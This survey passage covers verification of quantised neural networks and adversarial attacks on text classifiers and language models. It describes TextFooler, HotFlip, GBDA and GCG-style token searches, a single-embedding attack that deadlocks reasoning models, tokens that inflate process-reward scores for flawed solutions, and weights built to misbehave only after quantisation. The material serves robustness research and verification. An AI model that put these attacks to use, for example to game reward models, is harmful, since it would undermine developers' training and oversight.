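Engineers can quantise a finished network, or they can round the numbers during training and use straight-through gradients to adjust the weights. The second approach, quantisation-aware training, usually gives better accuracy at low bit widths. It can also make a large difference to the verifier. Zhang and colleagues trained the same digit classifier, with 64 hidden units, at four bit widths and ran QVIP on each version for up to two hours per question:

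| Bits | Accuracy | Radius 6: settled, average time | Radius 10: settled, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.80% | 90.7%, 165 s | 94.7%, 346 s |
| 6 | 97.08% | 96.9%, 12.6 s | 94.8%, 204 s |
| 8 | 97.10% | 100%, 0.2 s | 100%, 0.5 s |
| 10 | 96.89% | 100%, 0.4 s | 100%, 0.9 s |

The 8-bit network was hundreds of times faster to verify than the 4-bit one, with almost the same accuracy. This is probably because the versions with more bits were also more robust, so simple bounds settled more of the questions. The advantage disappeared at a radius of 30, where QVIP settled every question about the 4-bit network, in 2.7 seconds on average, but only 88% of those about the 8-bit network. Bit-vector solvers behave differently. In tests by Giacobbe and colleagues, dropping the last bit of every number roughly halved their running time.

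Training can also make a network easier to verify. For ordinary networks, training with provable bounds does this by leaving fewer ReLUs unstable. In a quantised network, the equivalent of a stable ReLU is a neuron whose range covers few steps or lies entirely beyond a clamp limit. A training program can encourage such neurons by propagating intervals through the rounded network and penalising any interval that allows a wrong class to win. For binarised networks, Jia and Rinard trained for many zero weights and low thresholds in 2020. A zero weight removes an input from the condition "at least *k* of *n*", and a low threshold reduces *k*, so the solver has smaller conditions to search.

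## Comparing a quantised network with its original

Engineers often test a network, or prove it robust, before quantising it, but neither result automatically carries over to the quantised copy. For example, a small network might compute one score, 0.6*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂, and answer A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.5 changes 0.6 to 0.5 and −0.4 to −0.5. For the input (5, 6), with no adversarial perturbation, the original's score is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and the copy's is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the original answers A and the copy answers B.

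The quantisation error, the copy's score minus the original's, is −1.1 here. Each weight fell by 0.1, so the error at any input is −0.1(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

### Robustness at different bit widths

More bits usually make a quantised copy more faithful to the original, but not at every input. The number 0.32 rounds to 0.5 in steps of 1/2, to 0.25 in steps of 1/4 and to 0.375 in steps of 1/8. If the network's answer depends on whether this number is above 0.3, the copies with one and three fractional bits agree with the original, but the copy with two does not.

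Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose robustness neither steadily improves nor steadily worsens as fractional bits are added. Every format they used stores the weights exactly, so the quantised copies differ only in how they round intermediate results. Around one input, the copy with two fractional bits has an adversarial example, while the copies with one and three bits have none. Around another input, the copies with one and three bits have adversarial examples and the copy with two bits has none.

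They then quantised a trained digit classifier to between 6 and 10 bits and ran exact verifiers on the original and on every copy, at a radius of one or two levels. The checks finished for 244 images:

| Bits | Both robust | Neither robust | Only the original robust | Only the copy robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 84.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 8.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
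| 9 and 10 | 91.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An image counts as robust only if the network also classifies the unaltered image correctly. The 6-bit copy misclassified 26.6% of the images before any attack, so much of the 25% in the first row reflects lost accuracy. At 9 and 10 bits, 0.4% is a single image.

The share of robust images never fell as bits were added, rising from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and staying there. Individual images switched in both directions, and some were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. For about a fifth of the images where both the original network and its 10-bit copy had adversarial examples, the one found for the original did not fool the copy.

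*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that some safety properties of small networks switched erratically between true and false as the number of bits changed. It suggests that these properties were already close to failing, so any small change could make them fail.

Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues report more reassuring figures in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They ran DLV, the verifier that searches a finite set of altered images, on the original networks and then made 8-bit copies without retraining. For 98.63% to 99.69% of the images that DLV had found robust, the copies classified every altered version correctly. But the researchers tested the copies only on the altered images generated for the originals and did not search for new ones, so the true figures may be lower. Between 52% and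 90% of the adversarial examples for the original CIFAR-10 network also fooled its copy, with subtle changes transferring least often.

These results also concern networks that nobody had tampered with. Weights can be prepared so that a model behaves normally at full precision and shows unwanted behaviour only after quantisation, as *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes. The quantised copy itself must therefore be tested.

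### Bounding the quantisation error

A property proved for the original network also holds for its quantised copy if the copy's scores stay close enough to the original's throughout the region that the proof covers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) defines a copy as having an error bound *B* over a region if each of its scores is within *B* of the original's at every input in the region. The region consists of the integer grid points within a chosen number of levels of a given input.

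One way to find such a bound is to compute the range of each network's score separately and subtract. If each input of the tiny network varies by up to 2 around (5, 6), the original's score lies between −1.4 and 2.6 and the copy's between −2.5 and 1.5, so subtraction puts the error between −5.1 and 2.9. The true error, −0.1(*x*₁ + *x*₂), lies between −1.5 and −0.7. The bound from subtraction is looser because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs.

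The tool QEBVerif instead carries the error itself from layer to layer. Suppose a unit has weights *w* in the original and *w*′ in the copy, its inputs in the original are *x*, and those in the copy differ from them by *e*. Before the activation function, the copy's value differs from the original's by

new error = w′·e + (w′ − w)·x + change in the bias ± half a step

The first term is the old error passing through the layer, the second comes from rounding the weights, and the last comes from rounding the result. In the tiny network *e* is zero, because both networks read the same input. (It need not be zero at the input. In the paper's scheme, the original divides a pixel by 255 and the copy divides it by 256.)

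If the tiny network's score becomes a hidden unit, the original applies ReLU to it, while the copy rounds it to a whole number and clamps it between 0 and 15. Rounding widens the error to between −2.0 and −0.2. The error after activation depends on which parts of the ReLU and the clamp the two units can reach. Here both units can output 0, where the error is 0, so the interval becomes −2 to 0. The true range is −1.8 to 0, if halves round to the nearest even number.

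QEBVerif also has a symbolic mode. Like linear bound propagation, it writes each network's values as linear formulas in the inputs, and it subtracts these formulas before computing a range. If the resulting bound is too loose, the tool encodes both networks in one integer program and searches for an input where the error reaches *B*. This makes the method complete, apart from rounding in the solver.

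Zhang and colleagues tested the bounds alone on 8-bit digit classifiers, with 30 images, a radius of three levels and five values of *B* from 1 to 8. The table shows how many of the 150 claims each method proved:

| Hidden layers | Subtraction | QEBVerif, intervals | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 units | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 units | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 units | 0 | 0 | 86 |
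| 2 of 512 units | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 units | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Some of the unproved claims may be false. On the largest network, going from 4 to 8 bits shrank the average symbolic interval from 50 to 6.2, while the interval from subtraction grew from 140 to 226. Subtraction mostly measures how much the scores vary across the region, and extra bits don't reduce that variation. But the symbolic mode can fail badly on coarsely quantised networks. On a 4-bit version of an ACAS Xu aircraft network, at a radius of 3, it proved none of 25 claims, while subtraction proved 15.

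### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points of the form

centre + t₁·g₁ + t₂·g₂ + … + tₘ·gₘ

where each *g* is a fixed vector and each *t*, called a noise symbol, can take any value from −1 to 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. A layer's multiplications and additions turn one zonotope exactly into another, and units that share a noise symbol stay linked. The difficulty lies in the activation step, where a quantised unit follows a staircase.

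Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, handle rounding and clamping in one step that needs only one new noise symbol. They enclose the whole staircase between two parallel lines, so that

output = λ·a + μ ± h

where *a* is the unit's value before rounding. There are six cases, depending on where the range of *a* lies relative to the clamp limits. In the example, the inputs are 5 + 2*t*₁ and 6 + 2*t*₂, so the copy's unit has *a* = −0.5 + *t*₁ − *t*₂, which runs from −2.5 to 1.5. This range crosses the lower clamp limit but not the upper one, and the calculation goes as follows:

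1. The smallest value of *a* is *l* = −2.5, and the largest output is *R* = 2, because 1.5 rounds to the even number 2.
2. The slope is λ = *R*/(*R* − *l* − 0.5) = 2/4 = 0.5.
3. The upper line has the offset −λ*l* = 1.25 and the lower line has −λ/2 = −0.25. Their midpoint is μ = 0.5, and *h* is half the distance between them, 0.75.
4. The output is 0.5*a* + 0.5 + 0.75*t*₃, which equals 0.25 + 0.5*t*₁ − 0.5*t*₂ + 0.75*t*₃.

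This zonotope runs from −1.5 to 2, while the actual outputs are 0, 1 and 2. Debbas and colleagues prove that no other pair of parallel lines encloses the staircase more tightly. A constrained version adds the inequalities "output ≥ 0" and "output ≤ 2", which remove the impossible negative values, but computing the final bounds then requires solving linear programs.

The method bounds the error by running one zonotope through each network and subtracting the results. The two zonotopes have separate noise symbols, so the bound again allows the networks different inputs. For the example unit, the error bound is −4.1 to 2.9, or −2.6 to 2 with the inequalities, compared with −2 to 0 from QEBVerif's interval method. Debbas and colleagues also tried sharing the input symbols between the networks, but this left the average width almost unchanged.

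They compared the method with QEBVerif's symbolic mode, though not with its integer program, on copies of ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, around one input. These are the average widths of the error intervals:

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | **1.4** | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | **4.7** | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | **74.0** |
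| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | **194.4** |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | **435.0** |

Constrained zonotopes give tighter bounds than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii, but looser ones at the other three and on average (a width of 230 against 145). Their advantage at small radii comes mainly from networks quantised to few bits. At a radius of 6, their bounds were 5.1 wide against QEBVerif's 34.3 at 6 bits, but 3.7 against 2.8 at 10 bits. At a radius of 19, the zonotope bounds barely changed with the number of bits, which suggests that, like subtraction, they mostly reflect the spread of the scores. Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 for constrained zonotopes and 564 for QEBVerif, so plain zonotopes could serve as a quick first check at small radii.

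### From an error bound to a proof

Suppose every score of the copy is within *B* of the original's throughout the region. The correct class can lose at most *B* and any other class can gain at most *B*, so

copy's margin ≥ original's margin − 2B

By the rule in the second section, the copy is therefore robust if a verifier proves that the original's margin is above 2*B* throughout the region. The user has to specify this threshold instead of zero when running the verifier. The bound must also cover all the scores. In its experiments on classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the predicted class, which does not limit how far a rival's score can rise.

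Bounding the error of the margin directly gives a tighter result, because errors common to both scores cancel. The tiny network's score is already such a margin. Within a radius of 2 around the input (10, 2), the original's score is at least 3.2 and the error is at least −1.6, so the copy's score is at least 1.6 and it answers A throughout. No such proof is possible around (5, 6), because the copy gives the wrong answer at that input.

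If the original's margin drops below 2*B* somewhere, the copy may still be robust, but the user has to verify it directly. The method also doesn't make it easier to prove a margin for the original, so it is mainly useful when the original is much easier to verify than the copy, or when one error bound can be reused for many claims.

### Catching disagreements at run time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, let the copy disagree with the original and detect when it might. Their system, CoMPAQt, computes one threshold per class before deployment:

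d(c) = the largest margin with which the copy answers c at any input where the original answers something else

At run time, if the quantised network's answer *c* has a margin above *d*(*c*), the original network must give the same answer. Otherwise the system runs a more precise network.

For the tiny network with inputs from 0 to 10, the copy never outputs A where the original outputs B, so *d*(A) is 0. The copy can output B where the original outputs A, with a margin of up to 1.67 near the input (6.67, 10), so *d*(B) is 1.67. At (5, 6) the copy outputs B with a margin of 0.5, which is less than *d*(B), so the system runs the original, which outputs A.

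The thresholds are hard to compute because they cover every possible input, not just a region around one image. CoMPAQt encodes both networks in an integer program. Describing an 8-bit unit exactly would take ten 0-or-1 variables, so CoMPAQt replaces the unit's step function with a sloping band, which takes at most two. It also adds bounds on how far each unit in the quantised network can be from its counterpart in the original. The solver stops after 1.5 hours, and a threshold from an unfinished run is still valid but may be higher than necessary.

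In the main version, the system moves through copies with more and more bits, up to the original. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit copy gives a margin of 2. The system skips the 12-bit copy, because a margin near 2 would be below its threshold of 5, and tries the 16-bit copy. If the 16-bit copy's margin is also too small, the system runs the original.

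The tests used small networks, mostly with two hidden layers of 50 units. On average, the thresholds guaranteed 54.7% of the test answers at 8 bits, 90.4% at 12 and 99.2% at 16. The thresholds are conservative. One 8-bit digit classifier agreed with its original on 98.7% of the test images, but the system could guarantee only 14% of its answers. For that network, starting at 8 bits used more computation than starting at 12, because most images needed a second run. Across all the networks, the multiplications needed an estimated 2.2 to 4.3 times less computation than the original's, depending on the starting precision. The device must store every version, including the original.

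If a device has no room for the original network, CoMPAQt can use several low-bit networks trained from different random starting points. It tries them in turn and warns the user if none passes its threshold. But an answer from the second network is guaranteed to match only that network's own original, which may disagree with the first network's original.

Rare disagreements can matter a lot when each answer affects the next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, with small networks choosing the manoeuvres once a second. On average, the 16-bit copies produced flight paths 4,669 feet from those of the original networks, and the 8-bit copies were off by 72,104 feet. CoMPAQt reproduced the original paths exactly. A different path isn't necessarily dangerous, and in the encounter they show in detail, the 8-bit copy still kept a safe distance.

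CoMPAQt guarantees that the corrected system agrees with the original, so the system reproduces the original's mistakes, including its responses to adversarial examples. The agreement also means that any robustness proof for the original applies to the corrected system without a larger margin. Both guarantees assume exact arithmetic. CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify and relies on a floating-point solver, so it may have the same rounding weaknesses that caused MIPVerify to produce false proofs.

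## Finding adversarial text

Image attacks make tiny changes, and rounding undoes some of them. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or words. A single edit can change both the meaning of a sentence and the values inside the network, for example in a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

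Even a misspelling can move a word's representation far from the original. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found that when "local" was changed to "loral", a character-level news classifier gave it a vector closer to those of "moral" and "coral" than to that of "local". Paraphrases of whole sentences can also be far from the originals. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) generated up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 financial news sentences and measured distances with a separate embedding model, on a scale from 0 to 2. The closest paraphrase was about 0.25 from its original.

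### Which sentences count as close

For images, a radius in levels defines the set of allowed inputs. Counting edits works less well for text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a review, the classifier should change its answer.

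The usual solution is to replace distance with a similarity score. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require an adversarial sentence to change the classifier's answer and to have a similarity score of at least ε with the original. The sentence should also read naturally, and people should still give it the original label. The similarity score comes from another neural network, so researchers who make a claim about text robustness also have to name that network and the threshold.

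Their attack, TextFooler, builds a list of substitutes for each word with three filters:

- The substitute must be among the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings made for finding synonyms, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of at least 0.7.
- It must be the same part of speech as the original word.
- The whole sentence, with the substitute in place, must stay above the similarity threshold.

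If every word of a 20-word review had 50 substitutes, there would be 1,000 sentences with one word changed, 475,000 with two, and about 10³⁴ altogether. A tester can therefore try every single change and perhaps every pair, but anything larger needs a search. (Guarantees that cover all the combinations are the subject of the next section.)

### Changing one word at a time

TextFooler needs only the classifier's scores for the texts it submits. The search goes as follows:

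1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the answer, add the rise in the score of the new class.
2. Rank the words by this number, leaving out function words such as "the".
3. Take the highest-ranked word and query the classifier with each of its substitutes.
4. If any substitute changes the answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
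5. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct score most, if any does, and move on to the next word.

The researchers tested the attack on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained further for each task. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per sentence on average. BERT also had to classify news articles, averaging 885 words, as real or fake. The attack cut its accuracy on that task from 97.8% to 19.3%, using 4,403 queries per article on average.

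This greedy search keeps only one altered sentence at a time and never undoes a change, so it can miss two substitutions that work only together. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best few altered sentences at every step. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten and found beam search more effective than greedy search, especially when they also required the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer.

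Later attacks mainly improve the list of substitute words. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on every classifier and dataset tested, with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. It also reports that some of its substitutes are not synonyms of the words they replace.

### Scoring swaps with the gradient

FinBERT, the classifier that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari studied, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A 20-token sentence therefore has 610,420 versions with one token replaced, and running the network on all of them is slow. HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement at once.

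The method represents each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the vocabulary, where the entry for the symbol in use is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing symbol *a* by symbol *b* subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another. If *J* is the network's error and *x* is the one-hot vector at that position, then to first order

estimated change in J = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One run of the network and one gradient calculation give all these derivatives, and the program then picks the largest difference. A symbol's embedding is linear in its one-hot vector, so the formula equals (embedding of *b* − embedding of *a*) · (gradient with respect to the embedding). Inserting a character counts as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word moves one place to the right. Deletion also counts as a series of swaps.

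HotFlip with beam search succeeded against the character-based news classifier on 98.16% of the texts. The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average when success required a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.5.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole jump from one embedding to the other. Consider a language with three words, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 4. A text is a single word, and the classifier's score is |*e* − 2.5| − 1, where *e* is the embedding. The answer is correct when the score is positive. At word A the score falls by 1 for each unit that *e* rises, so HotFlip gives these estimates for replacing A:

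| Word | Embedding | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (original) | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The estimate for B is exact, but the estimate for C wrongly predicts a clear success, because the score stops falling at 2.5 and then rises. A tester should therefore use the formula to shortlist candidates and then run the network on each one.

### Mixing words and returning to text

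An attacker can pretend that a position in the text holds a blend of several words, instead of switching from one word to another. The blend's embedding is the weighted average of the words' embeddings. The weights can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient methods.

In the three-word language, an equal mixture of B and C has the embedding (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and a score of −1, so the relaxed attack succeeds. But no adversarial text exists, because the classifier gets all three words right, including B and C, the two words nearest to the mixture. The one-pixel network from the second section also fails only between two storable values. If rounding an image stops it from fooling the network, the attacker can often fix this by changing a few pixels by another level, but the words nearest to a mixture may be unrelated to why the mixture fooled the classifier.

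GBDA, by Guo and colleagues, is a mixture attack designed to end in real text. It assigns an adjustable number to every vocabulary token at every position in the sentence. At each step it adds random noise to these numbers, divides them by a temperature *T*, and applies softmax to get weights that add up to 1. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so the token with the largest noisy number at each position is a sample from the softmax probabilities of the original numbers. As *T* falls, nearly all the weight at each position goes to one token, and the mixture approaches a single real token.

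Suppose the numbers for B and C are equal and A has no weight. At a temperature of 1, two thirds of the random mixtures fool the classifier. At 0.1 only 8% do, because most mixtures are then almost purely B or purely C. A search at a high temperature can therefore find many mixtures that fool the classifier but no text that does.

GBDA minimises the sum of the correct class's margin, a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a penalty for drifting from the original's meaning. After optimisation, it samples real tokens according to the weights and runs the classifier on each resulting sentence until one is misclassified or a limit is reached. Guo and colleagues note that the classifier labels some of these sentences correctly even when the optimisation succeeds.

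On three datasets that both studies used, the attacks had these effects on BERT:

| Dataset | TextFooler: accuracy before and after | Similarity | GBDA: accuracy before and after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 94.2%, 12.5% | 0.57 | 95.1%, 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0%, 6.6% | 0.74 | 97.3%, 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9%, 13.6% | 0.86 | 93.0%, 3.0% | 0.92 |

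GBDA did better on both measures, but it uses the network's gradients and TextFooler does not, and the studies trained separate copies of BERT. With GBDA, an attacker can also optimise against one model and then try the sampled sentences on another, using only the second model's predicted class. Guo and colleagues report that this matched or beat earlier black-box attacks.

### How much success survives

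Results on continuous embeddings and on real text can differ greatly. The clearest example comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single vector, placed before the question, to stop the model from ever finishing. On 50 school mathematics problems, the model reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector and only once without it.

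They then replaced the vector by the embedding of the nearest real token. The attack's loss, the quantity that the optimisation had reduced, went back to about its level before training. None of the following closed the gap:

- They added random noise to the vector during training, so that it would tolerate being moved. Training still worked with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's own embedding values, but projection to a token failed as before.
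- They projected the vector every 300 steps and continued training from there. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps did not shrink.
- They measured nearness in other ways, including cosine similarity.

The noise result makes sense because random changes to thousands of coordinates tend to cancel out, while the move to a real token is one large step in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues projected vectors and left direct searches over tokens to future work, so their result does not rule out a token with this effect.

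Direct optimisation of tokens can succeed if the attacker may add enough of them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a written solution and which developers use to train other models. They looked for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. A single free vector substantially raised the smallest model's scores. To obtain real tokens, they optimised mixtures of tokens and gradually increased a penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is 0.69 for an equal mixture of two tokens and 0 for a single token.

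Each figure is a mean score for eight solutions:

| Reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, no tokens | New problems, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

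One real token barely affected the smallest model, but 100 tokens quadrupled its score and also worked on problems that the search had not used. The attack mostly failed on the two larger models. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to one model's size and the other's scoring rule, which takes the lowest score of any step, so raising one step's score does not help. However, adding tokens lowered the Qwen model's score, which could also mean that the search was poor, and a failed search is weak evidence of robustness for text, as it is for images.

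Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compared a continuous model of paraphrasing with real paraphrases of ordinary sentences. The model treated each sentence's paraphrases as directions in which the sentence could move by any amount. It predicted that an attacker could change FinBERT's answer on 97% of the sentences at the largest distance allowed. Real paraphrases changed the answer on 11% of sentences when the search could try four per sentence, 31% with 25, and 39% with all of them, usually about 35.

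They attribute the gap to paraphrases that hardly covered the direction that mattered most to the classifier, and to a linear approximation that overstated how far the score would move. The continuous model was still useful for ranking sentences by vulnerability. Given one sentence whose classification a paraphrase could flip and one whose classification no paraphrase could, it ranked the first as more vulnerable 91% of the time. A tester could use this ranking to decide which sentences deserve a longer search.

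The mismatch also affects defences. When Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their news classifier with noise added to the character embeddings, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.16% to 87.43%. Retraining on real character swaps instead reduced it to 69.32%.

### Language models and the access each method needs

With a large language model, the attacker often looks for a short string of tokens to insert at a fixed place in a longer text. Write *M* for the model, *p* and *s* for the text before and after the inserted string *t*, and *y* for the desired output. The problem is then to find the *t* that minimises

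Σ L(M(p + t + s), y)

where *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*, and the sum runs over one or more texts. If the sum covers many texts, the result may work on others as well. The output can be a class, an embedding or the next words, so the same search methods apply to many kinds of model.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, released a software framework in June 2026 that puts 17 of these search programs behind one interface and records what each one needs from the model. The table covers some of them, along with TextFooler:

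| Method | How it chooses a change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ranks words by deletion, then tries synonyms | Text in, class scores out |
| HotFlip | Uses the gradient estimate alone | Tokens in, gradients out |
| GCG | Shortlists swaps by gradient, then runs the model on a sample of them | Tokens in, gradients out |
| GBDA | Optimises mixtures of tokens | Embeddings in, gradients out |
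| BEAST | Builds the string from tokens the model itself finds likely | Tokens in, full next-token scores out |
| RAL | Works like GCG, with random numbers in place of the gradient | Tokens in, loss out |
| Random search | Makes random changes and keeps improvements | Text in, loss out |

A token sequence found by a search can change when it is submitted as text. For example, the search may choose two tokens that spell "mo" and "od", but when someone types "mood", the tokeniser may encode it as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested. Several of the programs in *TROPT* therefore convert each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discard those that change. Saving an adversarial image as a file and loading it again serves the same purpose.

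Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 of the programs, giving each the same amount of computation, on four models that turn text into embeddings for search engines. Each program searched for 30 tokens that would bring a passage's embedding as close as possible to those of a set of queries. Across 96 tasks, the best average ranks were 2.31 for PAL, 2.48 for MAC and 3.14 for GCG, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant, which required a gap of at least 2.03. PAL and MAC are variants of GCG, and all three use the gradient to propose swaps and then run the model to check them. GBDA and PEZ, another method that optimises continuous embeddings, ranked below all three. That order may depend on the task, since adding a string of arbitrary tokens is easier than rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

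### What the constraints do to a success rate

Rules for preserving meaning can matter more than the search method. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded function words and swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found adversarial examples for only 41 of the film-review sentences that the classifier got right, or 2%. In one of them, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review.

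TextFooler attacked a network of the same design, also on film-review sentences, and reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8%, so it fooled the network on about 96% of the sentences the network had classified correctly. It could change any number of words, and its similarity threshold for words was 0.7. The two studies used different sets of reviews and different embeddings, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. Both the 2% and the 96% are hard to interpret without the rules each attack followed. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses HotFlip to generate training sentences, includes the similarity and part-of-speech conditions in its formula, which makes the allowed set explicit.

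GBDA treats similarity and fluency as penalties, so it can accept a less similar sentence if the classifier's margin falls far enough. After sampling, it checks only that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A set of sentences with an average similarity of 0.82 can therefore include some whose meaning has changed. An extra filter on the sampled sentences would exclude them and lower the success rate.

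Only people can confirm that an altered text keeps its correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify 600 news items, half of which HotFlip had altered by changing characters so that they fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the attack's success rate needs little correction for changed labels. Misspellings are easy to notice, but a few can be enough to do great damage to a character-based model. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced one such classifier to the accuracy of random guessing by changing five characters.

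Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to rate the grammar of TextFooler's sentences, label them, and judge their similarity to the originals. They report that the sentences passed all three checks. The judges saw film reviews and examples from a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but no AG News articles, where the automatic similarity score was only 0.57 when TextFooler attacked BERT.

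A tester can correct a reported attack success rate by having people label a random sample of the successful attacks. If an attack fools the classifier on 90% of sentences, but people say that the correct label changed in a fifth of those cases, the corrected success rate is 72%.

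## Certificates for text, and random smoothing on continuous and discrete inputs

An attack tries at most a few thousand versions of a text, but a certificate has to hold for every allowed version, of which there are about 10³⁴ for the 20-word review in the previous section. A verifier can produce a certificate by enclosing the allowed words in a continuous set and bounding the network's output over that set. The user can also replace the network's single prediction with a vote over its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input. This makes a certificate possible because a small edit can shift the vote only by a limited amount.

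### Enclosing every allowed word

A tester can fix a list of substitutes for each word. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues each published a way to use interval propagation to certify a classifier over all combinations of these substitutes. At every position, the verifier encloses the embeddings of the allowed words in a box, then propagates the boxes through the network as it would a box around an image. If the lists match those of the TextFooler attack, the proof covers every sentence the attack could produce, because its sentence-level filter only removes candidates.

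The calculation is exact for a classifier that averages the embeddings and applies a linear score. Each word then contributes separately to the score, so the worst sentence has the worst word at every position. Finding it requires scoring 51 words at each of 20 positions, or 1,020 in total.

For other networks, the box also includes points that are not words. In the previous section's three-word language, where A, B and C have the embeddings 0, 1 and 4, the classifier gets every word right but fails between B and C. The box runs from 0 to 4, so even a complete verifier cannot certify the classifier on it.

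A convex hull, which consists of the words' embeddings and all mixtures of them, is often tighter than a box. For example, if two words have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), a unit that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 0 everywhere on the hull. The box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so over the box the unit's output ranges from −1 to 1. When embeddings are one-dimensional, as in the three-word language, the hull and the box are the same.

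It helps to run each word through the first layer before enclosing anything. The three-word classifier is ReLU(*e* − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − *e*) − 1, and its two units give:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score is linear in the two units, so over the hull of these three points it is lowest at one of the words. That minimum is 0.5, which proves the claim. A box around the same points still fails, because it allows both units to be 0.

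This works only when each unit reads a single word. A unit that reads three neighbouring words with eight options each has 512 combinations, and a unit that reads the whole review has all 10³⁴.

### Transformers and edits that change the length

In a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, almost every unit depends on the whole text. Its attention layers take a weighted average of the words' vectors. The weights come from a softmax and always add up to 1, but interval propagation ignores this constraint because it bounds each weight separately. If two words each have an attention score between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both words have the value 10, the true average is always 10, but bounding the weights separately gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6. The scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the input, which loosens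 the bounds further, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. The vision transformers that proved difficult in the 2026 verifier competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, has more than 100 million.

Insertions and deletions cause another problem. When an attacker inserts a word, every later word moves one place to the right. The box at each position then also has to contain the neighbouring words and any word the attacker might insert.

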